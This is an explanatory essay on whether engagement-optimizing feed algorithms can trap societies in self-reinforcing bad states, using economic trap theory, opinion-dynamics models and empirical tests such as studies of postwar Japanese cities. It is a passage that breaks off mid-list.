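# Can Optimizing AI Systems Push Societies into Self-Reinforcing Bad Equilibria?

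## What is a self-reinforcing bad equilibrium?

A self-reinforcing bad equilibrium is a social condition that keeps recreating its own causes, even though a better one is possible under the same circumstances. Economists usually call it a trap. In the textbook case, poverty, people too poor to save cannot buy the tools or schooling that would raise their income, so they stay too poor to save. People now apply the same reasoning to artificial intelligence. Companies use AI systems to decide which posts people see, and they tune many of these systems for engagement, meaning clicks, replies, viewing time and return visits. If that tuning makes public life worse, an important question is whether the damage would continue after the tuning stopped.

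If a platform switched off a harmful ranking algorithm, society might recover quickly, over decades, or never. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that switching the feed algorithm on shifted users' political opinions, but switching it off for users who already had it did not shift their opinions back. That result is consistent with either a slow recovery or none, so we need terms that distinguish the two.

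### Steady states, thresholds and transition curves

An equilibrium, or steady state, is a state that a system stays in unless something disturbs it. It is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance. A marble at the bottom of a bowl is in a stable equilibrium. A marble balanced on the ridge between two bowls is also in equilibrium, but the lightest touch sends it into one of them. The ridge is a threshold, an unstable point between two stable states. A bowl's basin of attraction is the set of all starting points from which the marble rolls into that bowl.

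For societies, economists draw a transition curve, with this period's level of something (such as income or the share of people who pay bribes) on the horizontal axis and next period's level on the vertical axis. The level stays the same along the 45-degree line, rises where the curve is above that line, and falls where the curve is below it. Steady states lie where the curve crosses the line. If the curve goes from above the line to below it, from left to right, the steady state is stable because the level moves toward it from both sides. If the curve crosses in the other direction, the steady state is a threshold, and the level moves away from it on both sides.

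Bandiera, Burgess and colleagues draw such a curve in *Poverty Traps* for a household's productive capacity, which may be livestock, schooling or health. Their curve has two stable crossings with a threshold between them. Two otherwise identical households can then end up one rich and one poor, only because one started above the threshold and the other below it.

### Persistence, path dependence and multiple equilibria

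These terms are often used interchangeably, but they should not be. *Persistence and path dependence* (Allen and Donaldson, 2022) distinguishes them with a simple example, the share of a population that lives in one of two places.

Suppose the transition curve crosses the 45-degree line only once, from above. After any shock, the population eventually returns to the same split, at a speed that depends on the curve's slope. If the curve is nearly flat, the effect of a shock almost disappears by the next period. If the slope is just under one, most of each period's deviation carries over into the next, so the effects of a war or a flood stay visible for a very long time. This slow fading is called persistence, and it is temporary even though it can last for generations.

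Suppose there are two stable crossings. A temporary shock that pushes the population share across the threshold has a permanent effect, because the system settles into a different steady state after the shock ends. Allen and Donaldson call this path dependence. It can happen only where there is more than one steady state, but even then a society may never leave its current state if no shock is large enough.

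(A warning for anyone who goes on to the economics literature: Allen and Donaldson keep the word "multiplicity" for a different situation, in which one and the same starting point could lead to more than one outcome next period. For traps, what counts is multiple stable steady states.)

A system's conditions can change as well as its state. For example, a government may raise a tax and later cut it back, or a platform may adopt a ranking rule and later drop it. The system shows hysteresis if it doesn't return to its earlier state when the old conditions are restored, so that reversal takes a larger change in the opposite direction.

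### Why feedback is not enough

Most warnings about traps begin with a loop, such as poverty reducing saving and low saving prolonging poverty. A loop of this kind is necessary for a trap but not sufficient. Kraay and McKenzie (2014) show this most clearly, with a pair of diagrams in *Do Poverty Traps Exist?* that explain the idea of a trap, though they go on to doubt that the idea fits many poor countries.

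Both diagrams show a country that produces output from capital, with diminishing returns, and invests whatever it saves. Population growth and wear reduce capital per person, so the country needs a certain amount of investment to keep it constant. Capital per person grows when saving exceeds that amount and shrinks when saving is below it. The feedback comes from the saving rate, which is low while capital per person is below some level z and high above it.

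Some illustrative numbers help. Let output equal the square root of capital, and let population growth and wear use up 10% of capital per person each year. A country that saves 10% of its income settles at a capital stock of 1, where it saves 0.1 and loses 0.1. A country that saves 20% settles at 4, where output is 2 and both saving and losses are 0.4. Everything now turns on where z lies:

- If z is 2, there is a trap. A country with capital of 1.9 slides back to 1, and a country with 2.1 climbs to 4.
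- If z is 0.8, there is none. A poor country saving 10% is heading for 1 anyway, passes 0.8 on the way, starts to save 20%, and carries on to 4.
- If z is 5, there is no trap either, though the news is worse. Even a country that starts out rich cannot hold a capital stock of 5, so it falls below z, cuts its saving and ends up at 1.

Kraay and McKenzie's two diagrams correspond to the first two cases. In all three cases, wealth raises saving and saving raises wealth, but only one case has two stable states.

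The transition curve shows why. If an unbroken curve has two stable crossings with the 45-degree line, it must also cross the line from below somewhere between them, and it must be steeper than the line at that point. This means that one extra unit today leads to more than one extra unit next period. (In the savings case, the curve instead gets over the line through a sudden jump in investment.) Weaker feedback magnifies shocks and slows recovery, but the system still returns to the same equilibrium.

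The biologist René Thomas conjectured in 1981 that a system with several steady states must contain a positive circuit, a loop of influences whose plus and minus signs multiply to a plus. *Graphic requirements for multistationarity* (Soulé, 2003) proved this for a broad class of systems of differential equations, under some technical conditions. Without those conditions the conjecture can fail, as in one counterexample where variables sit exactly at the edge of their permitted range. A positive circuit does not guarantee a second steady state, as *Differential and graphical approaches to multistability theory for chemical reaction networks* (2007) points out.

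In *The smallest chemical reaction system with bistability*, Wilhelm (2009) looked for the simplest set of chemical reactions with two stable states. Besides the positive loop, the system needed a reaction that filters out small stimuli, so that "off" is stable, and another that stops growth from exploding. The social equivalents are that a few offenders must fail to recruit many others, and that growth in offending must level off at some point.

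Models of collective behavior can also have one stable state or two, depending on their parameters. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* models people who act once enough of their contacts do. Participation in that model has either one stable level or two with a threshold between them. In *The evolution of polarization in the legislative branch of government*, the outcome depends on a single parameter. Polarization settles at the same level from any starting point if the parameter is below 1, but if it is above 1, polarization goes to zero or to the maximum, depending on which side of a tipping point it started.

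### A worked example: hostile posting

Let x be the share of people on a platform who post hostile content, and let next period's share be

next x = 3x² − 2x³ + c,

kept between 0 and 1. The number c is the feed's push toward hostility. The rest of the formula has a simple reading. Each person looks at three others chosen at random and posts hostile content next time if at least two of the three did so this time. When 10% of people are hostile, that rule alone brings the share down to 2.8%. When 60% are, it raises the share to 64.8%.

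With no push (c = 0), the steady states are 0, 0.5 and 1. The states at 0 and 1 are stable, and 0.5 is the threshold between them. Under identical conditions, a platform can therefore stay either civil or hostile, depending on which side of the threshold it starts.

Now the platform adopts a feed that rewards hostility. A steady state away from the two ends requires c = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x). For shares between 0 and 1, the right-hand side peaks at about 0.096, when x is about 0.21. So a push smaller than 0.096 raises x slightly in the civil state, and a larger one eliminates that state. The table shows what happens to a platform that starts civil as the push rises and then falls, with enough time at each step for the share to settle.

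| Feed's push, c | Stable low share | Threshold | Stable high share | Where the platform settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 0.10 | none | none | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.05 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| −0.10 | 0 | none | none | 0 |

The push is zero in both the first and fifth rows, but nobody is hostile in the first and everybody is in the fifth. This is hysteresis. Switching the algorithm off makes the civil state possible again, but the platform stays hostile. To return the platform to the civil state, c has to fall below about −0.096, which means the feed has to actively work against hostile posts until the hostile share drops below the threshold.

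Whether dropping the algorithm reverses the harm also depends on when the platform does it. At c = 0.10, the share of hostile users takes about 38 periods to rise from 0 to 1. If the platform drops the algorithm after 30 periods, when a third of users are hostile, the share falls below 2% within four more. If it waits until period 36, the share is 73% and keeps rising even without the algorithm. Between the tenth and twentieth periods, the share rises only from about 20% to 23%, so an observer at that stage could reasonably conclude that the harm had leveled off.

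Published models with richer assumptions behave in much the same way. Törnberg, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the emergence of affective polarization in the social media society*, simulated 200 agents who each hold one of four identities and grow more attached to it when others respond well. Each agent had eight contacts, and the researchers raised the number chosen for similarity rather than nearness from zero to eight, then lowered it back to zero. The strongest identity stayed dominant even after all contacts were local again. This hysteresis began to break down when the researchers cut the rate at which agents moved at random from 2% to 0.5%. Macy, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Polarization and tipping points*, modeled a legislature of 100 members in two parties and also found different tipping points on the way up and on the way down. They present this as a hypothesis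 to test, which seems right, because a simulation can show that a trap follows from certain assumptions but not that people satisfy them.

There is experimental evidence on one of those assumptions. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, used a browser extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from randomly chosen users for six weeks. The content those users produced became less toxic, so seeing hostile posts does seem to make people post more hostile content themselves. But a trap requires this effect to be strong enough that, over some range, one extra hostile poster leads to more than one further hostile poster, and a fall in toxicity does not by itself establish that.

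### Slow recovery that looks like a trap

Suppose a different platform has one steady state, at which 10% of users post hostile content. Each period, the gap between the current share and 10% shrinks by 2%. The platform's transition curve is therefore a straight line with a slope of 0.98.

A bad algorithm drives the share up to 60%, and the company then removes the algorithm. Five periods later the share is still 55%. Undoing half of the shock takes about 34 periods, and undoing nine-tenths takes about 114. If a period is a year, full recovery takes longer than a human lifetime. The change is still reversible drift, with no threshold and no second stable state. But a researcher with five years of somewhat noisy data would see the share stuck near 55% after the cause was gone, which is roughly what a trap would look like too.

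### Why the difference matters for policy

A one-off intervention can end a trap if it is large enough to cross the threshold. Economists call this a big push. On the first platform, with everyone hostile and the algorithm already gone, one period of suppression drastic enough to cut the hostile share to 40% brings it below the threshold. Hostility then falls under 1% within six periods with no further effort. Permanent mild suppression, at c = −0.05, leaves 94% of users hostile. In Kraay and McKenzie's trap diagram, the equivalent of a big push is foreign aid that finances investment until capital passes z, after which the country's own saving finances further growth.

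Drift requires a different remedy, and the essential step is to remove its cause. The damage then reverses on its own, though perhaps too slowly for the people living through it. A big push would speed up the recovery, and might well be worthwhile for that reason, but recovery does not require one.

A society can have a single steady state that is bad, in which case a one-off push brings only temporary relief. Malthus's theory of population is an early example. As Bandiera and colleagues describe it, rising income leads to more births, and the larger population cancels the gain. The process involves plenty of feedback but has only one steady state. Similarly, suppose a platform's only steady state is 60% hostile, because of who uses it and what they want from it, and half of any gap from that level closes each period. If a campaign cuts hostility to 10%, it will be back above 58% after five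 periods. Kraay and McKenzie make the same point about a country that is poor because its productivity is low. Extra capital has no long-run effect there unless something also changes the productivity.

Some economists also call this last situation, with its single low equilibrium, a "structural" trap. Kraay and McKenzie don't call it a trap, and neither do Bandiera and colleagues, who give a practical reason for the distinction. Where there are two equilibria, the lasting effect of a large one-off transfer can justify it, but households with a single low equilibrium need regular support for as long as the conditions that keep them poor remain.

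## How could an optimizing algorithm create a trap?

The hostile-posting example took the feed's push toward hostility as given. In a real ranking system, that push depends on what users do, which in turn depends on what the system has already shown them. If this feedback is strong enough, it could create a second stable state where there would otherwise be only one.

### The loop, step by step

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, built a small version of the loop and ran it with human participants. One after another, people saw a list of ten news articles about the same event, from outlets across the political spectrum. Each person clicked on one article and could then like or share it. Every round had four steps:

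1. The system measures behavior, in this case the click and any like or share.
2. It scores a proxy for what people value. An article earns 1 point for a click and 1 + η points if the reader also likes or shares it, where η is the platform's reward for active engagement.
3. It changes what people see, by moving the articles with the most points to the top. Left-wing, centrist and right-wing users can have a common ranking or separate ones.
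4. It learns from the changed behavior, because the next person chooses from the new order.

The researchers first estimated how people behave, using 432 participants and lists of articles in random order. Moving an article up one place multiplied its chance of a click by about 1.09. People preferred articles from their own side, and users at the two extremes liked or shared about half of what they clicked, compared with 30–40% for everyone else. So extreme users give out more points, which moves their favorite articles up the list. Milder users on the same side then click on those articles partly because they are near the top.

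A second experiment, with 1,534 participants, compared a single ranking based only on clicks with separate rankings that gave 100 extra points for a like or share. Under the separate rankings, left- and right-leaning users clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side. This is good evidence that the loop changes what people read, but the experiment did not measure what they believed afterward.

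D'Ignazi and colleagues did not look for a second stable state, but their estimates suggest that feedback from clicks is weak. In a ranking based only on clicks, an article with a lucky early lead can stay above the one just below it only if the lower article is less than 9% more appealing, so luck can fix the order only of articles with nearly equal appeal. Points in the model also never expire. If the platform stopped rewarding likes, the old scores would dominate the ranking until enough ordinary clicks had accumulated. This would look like a trap, but the ranking would mostly just be changing slowly.

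### Predictions that change what they predict

A ranking system usually contains a model that predicts what each user will click on, and its predictions alter the clicks. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this situation its name and its mathematics. Let θ be the model's settings, and let D(θ) be the data that people generate while that model is in use. Retraining on the latest data gives

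θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ),

where z is a data point, ℓ is the model's error and E is the average. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it has produced returns the same model.

Retraining leads to a single stable model from any starting point if εβ/γ is below 1. Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, while β and γ describe the curvature of the error, which limits how far the best model moves when the data change. This is the same rule about slopes that applied to the transition curve. Suppose the share of users who click on political posts is 0.2 + 0.5θ, where θ is the share the model predicts. A model that starts at 0 retrains to 0.2, then 0.3, then 0.35, and approaches 0.4. The predictions double the share who click, from 0.2 to 0.4, but there is only one steady state.

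Stronger responses can be self-defeating or self-fulfilling. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives a hospital example of a self-defeating response. A model flags patients who are likely to be readmitted, and staff treat them successfully. Retraining on the good results leads the next model to underestimate the risk for similar patients, who may then go without the treatment. Perdomo and colleagues use an extreme case in which the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is at most ½ and 0 whenever it is higher, so repeated retraining makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

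If the response is reversed, the outcome is 1 when the prediction is above ½ and 0 otherwise. For example, a platform that predicts people want political fights shows them fights, and they come to click on them. Retraining now has two stable points, 0 and 1, and the model makes no errors at either. A company that checked only the model's accuracy would see nothing wrong at the worse point.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, proved that common learning methods settle down however people respond, provided that the platform may pick at random among the successive models. In the jumping example, a learner that averages all past data hovers near ½. Farina and Perdomo see this as a reason why ordinary training prevents runaway loops. It is less reassuring about traps, which are themselves stable, and their theorem does not say whether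 the stable point is a good one. (Language models that train on text from earlier models are in a similar loop.)

### Recommendations that change what people want

Performative prediction describes changes in data, whatever their cause. Induced preference change is more specific: the recommendations alter users' own opinions or tastes. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, model it with an equation that, for one user, one topic and no friends, reduces to

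dx/dt = −a(x − x₀) + (u − x).

The user's current opinion is x, and u is the position of the recommended content. The first term pulls x back toward the user's inner belief x₀ with strength a, and the second pulls it toward u. If a is 0.5, x₀ is 0.2 and the feed always shows content at 0.8, the opinion settles at 0.6. When the recommendations stop, the second term disappears and the opinion returns to 0.2.

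An engagement-seeking feed changes u as the user's opinion changes. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) describes an earlier model in which recommendations made a user's opinions more extreme, which in turn raised engagement. Suppose the feed shows content k times as strong as the user's current opinion, capped at −1 and 1. With k = 1.2, there is still one steady state, at 0.33. With k = 2, there are two stable states, at −0.6 and 0.73, separated by a threshold at −0.2. A user whose inner belief is mildly positive can therefore get stuck at −0.6 if their opinion falls below the threshold. But this trap exists only while the feed is running, and the user's opinion returns to 0.2 from either state once it is switched off.

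Mariano and Frasca ask when a platform that optimizes over the long run would avoid such behavior. Their platform is rewarded when recommendations match opinions and penalized for extreme opinions, for moving people away from what they would otherwise have believed, and for pushing too hard. With a single user, the system is guaranteed to be well behaved if the penalty weight on opinions times the penalty weight on pushing exceeds a quarter of the squared engagement weight. Doubling the engagement weight therefore quadruples the product needed to meet this condition. Below that threshold, the "optimal" policy may be unstable.

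Two stable states can also arise because people reject content too far from their views. *On personal recommendations in social networks* (Grünter, Johansson and Fontan, 2026) models a person with opinion x who is recommended content at u. The content contributes u·exp(−α(u − x)²) to the person's next opinion, so its effect fades with distance. For α = 4, the outcome changes at a recommendation of about 0.78. A neutral population that is recommended 0.7 ends up at 0.7. At a recommendation of 0.9, the population ends up near 0.05 unless it started above roughly 0.55. This bistability is proven, but the platform in the model promotes a fixed opinion rather than maximizing engagement, and the lower state is mostly a failure to persuade.

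### Why the feedback has to run between people

A trap requires a steep response, and the harm can outlast the algorithm only if enough of that response comes from people's effects on one another. In the hostile-posting example, it came from a strategic complementarity, meaning that people were more willing to post hostile content when others did. They could therefore keep the hostility going after the platform dropped its algorithm.

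Hata, Lambiotte and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulating Collective Opinion through Social Network Intervention*, give a fuller example. They simulated 400 users whose opinions fade toward neutral unless like-minded contacts reinforce them. Two opposed camps can persist only if

d < κ tanh(αd/2),

where d is the largest disagreement across which people still influence each other, κ is the strength of contact and α is how controversial the issue is. In one simulation d was 0.7, α was 3 and κ was about 1, so the right-hand side was 0.78 and the camps could persist. The researchers then weakened all contact by 20%, as a platform might by hiding some posts. That lowered the right-hand side to 0.63, the camps collapsed, and most users moved to the same side of the issue with strong opinions. They stayed there after contact returned to its old strength.

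This is path dependence in the strict sense, and an intervention that might have looked calming caused it. A larger cut in contact would not have solved the problem either. Weakening contact by more than two-thirds makes neutrality the only stable state, but it becomes unstable again once contact returns.

### A claimed trap in hate speech

*Platform-Driven Hate Speech* (Solferino, 2026) applies an epidemic model to a platform that profits from hateful content. People in the model are susceptible, protected (for instance by media literacy), spreading hate, recovered or harmed. Spreaders convert others at a rate β = β₀(1 + φγ), where γ is the platform's amplification and φ is how effective that amplification is. Solferino states that above a critical γ the model has two stable states, one with little hate and one with a lot, so a single viral event could permanently move a society from the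 first to the second.

The model's assumptions do not produce two stable levels of hate, which would be just the kind of trap that people worry about. For hate to hold steady, each spreader must recruit exactly one replacement, which means that susceptible and protected people together must make up a share r/β of the population, where r is the rate at which spreaders stop. Everyone else is spreading, recovered or harmed, and all of those groups grow with the number of spreaders, so only one number of spreaders gives that share. Solferino proves this uniqueness for any fixed amplification but later asserts that there can be two stable levels. The argument for the second claim is only a sketch, and it yields two positive solutions where the claim needs three.

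The simulations have a related problem, which is that their reported results don't satisfy the model's own steady-state conditions. Solferino reports that 7.9% of people spread hate when the platform chooses its own amplification, and that a tax that ends amplification cuts this to 0.4%. In the reported result with amplification, 84% of people are susceptible or protected, but the steady-state condition requires 35%. Solving the conditions with the model's own parameter values gives about 3.1% of people spreading hate with amplification and 2.1% without, a reduction of a third rather than 95%. Solferino took some parameter values from earlier studies and chose others to give a sensible-looking tax. None was estimated from platform data, and Solferino leaves calibration to future work.

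A small change to the model would produce two stable states. The model holds amplification constant, but a feed that learns from engagement would amplify hate more as hate became more common. Let x be the share of users who spread hate, and suppose everyone else can be recruited. Suppose also that spreaders quit at 1.25 times the rate at which a lone spreader would recruit, so that hate dies out without the feed, and that the feed multiplies recruitment by 1 + 5x. The stable states are then 0 and 73%, with a threshold between them at 6.8%. An outbreak that reaches 5% of users fades, and one that reaches 10% grows to 73%. Here too, switching off the feed ends the trap, because recruitment falls below quitting at every level of x.

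### Fatigue, exit, competition and regulation

Counter-forces can eliminate the high-hate state in the same example. It disappears if people tire of hostility faster, so that the quitting rate rises from 1.25 to more than 1.8, or if regulation or a design change cuts the feed's responsiveness from 5 to below about 2.6. Either change only has to make the response less steep, not remove all the feedback.

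Users can provide some of this resistance themselves. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, show mathematically that people who cut their consumption in response to a feed's influence can prevent or limit shifts in their opinions while still benefiting from the platform. Platforms can help by mixing in more varied content. In the model of *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), this weakens the loop but reduces engagement somewhat, which is a reason to doubt that platforms would do much of it voluntarily.

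Exit is less dependable because the hostile share of those who remain rises if the people who leave are mainly those who dislike hostility. Solferino notes that competition can also work in either direction, depending on whether platforms compete on safety or engagement.

### A feed that changes the speed but not the destination

An optimizing feed might also move a society faster toward a state it would have reached with an ordinary feed. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (Araújo, 2026) models people who hold opinions between −1 and 1 and divide a fixed amount of attention between their physical surroundings and a platform. Online, they move toward views less than 0.3 away from their own, ignore those between 0.3 and 0.9 away, and move further from those more than 0.9 away.

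Once two camps have formed at y and −y, they move apart at a speed of 2ληp·y, where λ is the share of attention that goes to the platform, η is the strength of the repulsion, and p is the fraction of the feed that comes from the other camp. For a neutral feed, p is one half. For a controversial feed, which favors content about 0.8 away from the user's own opinion, p is almost 1 when the camps first form, so people radicalize about twice as fast. But as the camps move further apart than that, the feed shows less content from the other side, and the separation slows sharply. In simulations that ran for 80 time units, polarization (the variance of opinions, which cannot exceed 1) reached 0.98 with the neutral feed, 0.89 with the controversial one and 0.66 with a feed that favored similar views. When Araújo set the preferred distance at 0.9 or more, the controversial feed produced the same final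 result as the neutral one.

There is no threshold in λ. In the two-camp version, any attention to a platform that shows some of the other side drives people outward, and the design of the feed determines how long this takes. Replacing the controversial feed with a neutral one would therefore not bring people back. Abandoning the platform would not bring them back either, because people offline listen only to those whose views are within 0.3 of their own. The damage would last for reasons other than the optimization.

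All this depends on repulsion, for which the evidence is mixed. Araújo cites laboratory experiments that found little sign of it. Without repulsion, the neutral feed reduces fragmentation, while the feed that favors similar views preserves it. Araújo also did not calibrate any of the parameters to data.

### When everyone chases likes

Users optimize too. *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (Kanik and Hakobyan, 2024) models people with fixed opinions who choose what to post partly to collect likes. Suppose 10 of 100 users are neutral on an issue, 45 are on each side, and users like only posts that match their own opinion. With one set of the paper's parameter values, each like is worth 3 on an honest post and 1 on an insincere one. A neutral user can expect a payoff proportional to 10 × 3 = 30 from honesty and 45 × 1 = 45 from taking a side, so all ten take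 a side and neutral posts disappear. If each post reaches a quarter of users, the ten end up worse off than if all of them had been honest, because their feeds now contain nothing they agree with.

Kanik and Hakobyan call this a popularity trap, but it has only one equilibrium. The likes a post receives depend on its readers' fixed opinions, not on what other people post, so there is no complementarity. If the ten neutral users all agreed to be honest for a week, each would still gain by taking a side the week after. Changing the payoffs would help, for example by showing each post only to a small number of like-minded users, so that joining a bigger camp no longer brings a bigger audience.

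### Where real platforms stand

These models show that an engagement loop can have two stable states, and under what conditions, but they don't show that any real platform meets those conditions. Nobody has measured the quantities behind thresholds such as a recommendation strength of 0.78 or a feed responsiveness of 2.6 on a working platform. D'Ignazi and colleagues estimated the behavior in their model from data on people, but the data came from paid sessions with ten articles.

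The models give conflicting results about which designs are dangerous. Personalization makes reading more extreme in D'Ignazi and colleagues' simulations, slows radicalization in Araújo's, and encourages sincerity in Kanik and Hakobyan's. The results differ mostly because the models make different assumptions about people: that they click on what their own side promotes, that they recoil from distant views, or that they want likes. To learn which of these matters most on a given platform, researchers need data rather than more simulations. The data should show how groups with different starting levels of hostility or extremism respond to the same feed, and what happens to them after the feed changes back.

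## How can researchers tell a trap from slow, reversible change?

Economists have looked for traps in household incomes and city sizes for decades, and have developed about half a dozen tests to distinguish a trap from slow, reversible change. The weakest test requires only data on how incomes or city sizes are distributed at one point in time, while the strongest requires raising the suspected cause, lowering it again and waiting to see whether the outcome reverses.

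### Two peaks in a snapshot

If there are two stable states, people should gather around them, so a graph of how many people are at each level should have two peaks. The graph should have one peak if people are drifting toward a shared steady state.

Random shocks to income can hide a trap by merging the two peaks in the income distribution. Arunachalam and Shenoy (2017), in *Poverty Traps, Convergence, and the Dynamics of Household Income*, simulated 4,000 households in a poverty trap, using the income distribution of rural India. When the shocks were small (a standard deviation of 0.1 in log income), two groups were obvious. When the standard deviation was 0.55, only one peak was visible, although the trap was still there. But researchers also need sizeable shocks to detect a trap, as Karlan, Raswan and Udry (2026) explain in *The Sisyphean Pursuit of Evidence for Poverty Traps*. Without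 them, nobody is ever near the threshold, so the data contain no information about what happens there.

Two peaks can also appear without a trap, when two groups each have their own single steady state. In the Indian data, Arunachalam and Shenoy found that upper-caste households were heading for nearly three times the wealth of households from the most disadvantaged castes.

### An S-shaped transition curve

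With data on the same people at two dates, researchers can plot the transition curve, which relates people's later outcomes to their earlier ones. If there is a trap, the curve should be S-shaped, with a threshold in the middle. If the change is slow and reversible, the curve should cross the 45-degree line, where outcomes stay the same, only once.

*Why do people stay poor?* (Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues, 2026) shows that this test is reliable only if people are alike or researchers can measure every difference that matters. Suppose there are two kinds of household. The first has a single steady state at assets of 2, the second has a single steady state at 10, and households of both kinds close half the gap to their steady state each year. Shocks scatter households around their steady states, so most households with few assets are of the first kind and most with many are of the second.

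| Assets this year | Share of households with the high steady state | Average assets next year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 10% | 2.9 |
| 5 | 30% | 4.7 |
| 6 | 50% | 6.0 |
| 7 | 70% | 7.3 |
| 9 | 90% | 9.1 |
| 10 | 95% | 9.8 |

The averages rise at 2, fall at 3 and 5, rise again at 7 and 9, and fall at 10. They form an S-shape with an apparent threshold at 6, but no household in the example has a threshold. If a charity raised a low-type household's assets from 2 to 8, they would fall to 5 after one year, 3.5 after two, and 2.75 after three.

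Mixing different kinds of households can hide a real trap just as easily. Suppose half of all households have stable states at 2 and 8 with a threshold at 5, and a household in this group with assets of 4 falls to 3.5. The other half are more productive and have a single steady state at 12, and a household in this group with assets of 4 rises to 8. The average for households that start at 4 is then 5.75. The averaged curve stays above the line of constant assets at every level up to 8, so a researcher would conclude that every household's assets were growing.

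Even the choice of units can matter. Say three households have assets of 9 this year, and 4, 8 and 16 next year. Their average next year is 9.3, so the group seems to be growing. Researchers often average logarithms instead, to limit the influence of a few very large values, and that average corresponds to 8, so the same group seems to be shrinking. Balboni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the plain average traces the curve of the household with mean productivity and the logarithmic one traces that of the median household. In their own data from Bangladesh, the curve crosses the line three times in logarithms and never dips below it in plain units. (Economists are still arguing about what those data show.)

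### The chance of falling back

Arunachalam and Shenoy designed a test that does not depend on the height of the curve. Suppose a household has stable states at wealth levels of 2 and 8, with a threshold at 5. At 4.5 it will probably lose wealth, and at 5.5 it will probably gain, so the chance of a loss drops as wealth rises past the threshold. With only one stable state, the chance of a loss does not drop, because a richer household is more likely to be above that state and to fall back.

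To run the test, researchers record whether each household's income fell between two dates, discard the richest and poorest 2.5%, and sort the rest into ten bins by starting income. They then find the largest drop, from one bin to the next one up, in the share of households that lost income. A drop bigger than chance would produce is evidence of a trap.

In simulations, the test almost never detected a trap where none existed. It detected the larger traps nearly every time when shocks had a standard deviation below 0.5, and it was far better than the two-peaks test at detecting a small one. At 0.6, though, it detected the small trap less than 20% of the time. It also coped with what Arunachalam and Shenoy call a poverty morass, which a short study would easily mistake for a trap because poor households' incomes grow very slowly for years before growth speeds up. In real Indian data from 1969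 to 1999, Arunachalam and Shenoy found no income level at which the chance of a loss dropped significantly.

This test works even if the threshold varies moderately between households, but it can miss a trap that affects only some households if many untrapped households have similar incomes. If everyone's income is growing fast, losses may be too rare to compare, so researchers have to look for below-average growth instead.

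### What a temporary shock leaves behind

The methods described so far rely only on observation. A large temporary shock provides another test because it moves people or places away from where they would otherwise be. If change is slow and reversible, the effect of the shock always fades, whereas in a trap it can be permanent.

The Allied bombing of Japan in the Second World War was such a shock. American bombers targeted 66 cities, and the median target lost half of its buildings. *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (Davis and Weinstein, 2008) compares the wartime losses and postwar growth of 114 cities, some of them barely touched, and of eight manufacturing industries within them. The industries matter because geography might return a city to its old size without restoring its old mix of industries. The damage also varied within cities. In Nagoya, machinery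 output fell by more than 35% relative to the national industry between 1938 and 1948, while ceramics rose by 21%.

Their test compares each city's change during the shock with its change during the recovery, measured in logarithms so that equal losses and gains cancel. With one steady state, a city should later regain 0.5 if the log of its share of national output falls by 0.5. If the bombing tipped it into a lower steady state, 0.3 below the old one, it should regain only 0.2. On a plot of recovery against shock, the hardest-hit cities would then lie on a separate line, parallel to the line for the others.

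Japan's bombed cities did not permanently lose their share of the country's manufacturing. Among the ten cities that lost the most buildings per person, the median city's share fell by nearly 25% between 1938 and 1948, and the median gain in share between 1948 and 1969 was 40%. Davis and Weinstein fitted models with one to four steady states. The model with one steady state scored best for total manufacturing and for individual industries. For population, a model with two scored slightly better, but it implied that bombed cities ended up about 10% larger, whereas a trap would have kept them smaller.

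Individual industries recovered less fully than cities did. For each unit of wartime loss, cities regained about 1.03 units of population and 0.74 of manufacturing, while industries regained 0.66. The shortfall for industries is statistically significant only when Hiroshima is included. This looks more like slow drift than a second steady state. However, the test assumes that the same proportional loss would tip every city and every industry. If Tokyo's threshold were a 40% loss and Osaka's a 70% loss, pooling the two could hide a real trap, as it does with households.

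### Why recovery does not rule out a second equilibrium

Takeda and Yamagishi (2024), in *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, raise a deeper problem with the Japanese evidence. They studied blocks within Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb destroyed almost every structure within two kilometers of the center and did much less damage on the outskirts. Within five years, the old pattern had returned, and the center was again the main hub. Measured advantages such as altitude and access to water did not explain the recovery.

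Takeda and Yamagishi's model assumes that people look ahead when they choose where to live and work, and that density makes a block more attractive by raising productivity and improving amenities. Without these effects of density, the model could not reproduce the recovery. With them, it has an additional equilibrium in which the center never recovers, because nobody moves back if they expect no one else to.

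So the same ruins could have led to either outcome, which Allen and Donaldson call multiplicity. The bomb destroyed the center but perhaps not the belief that it would recover. Takeda and Yamagishi suggest that reconstruction plans, property rights, the tram network and even the ruined castle may have sustained that belief. The failed recovery exists only in their model, which they estimated from data for 1955 to 1975, after the center had revived. Unmeasured advantages of the center may also have helped it recover. Still, their result shows that recovery is weak evidence against multiple equilibria when the shock leaves expectations intact. An experiment that hides hostile posts for a month without changing what users expect from one another afterward has the same weakness.

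### When can history matter permanently?

Instead of waiting for a shock, researchers can try to measure the feedback. Allen and Donaldson give the conditions for a model in which people are drawn to places by wages and amenities. Let a be the percentage by which a place becomes more attractive when its current population is 1% larger, and let b be the same figure for its population a generation ago. Let θ measure how readily people move to better places. If θa is below 1, so that people's choices settle down within each generation, there are two further conditions:

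- If a + b is negative, there is only one steady state, whatever the geography.
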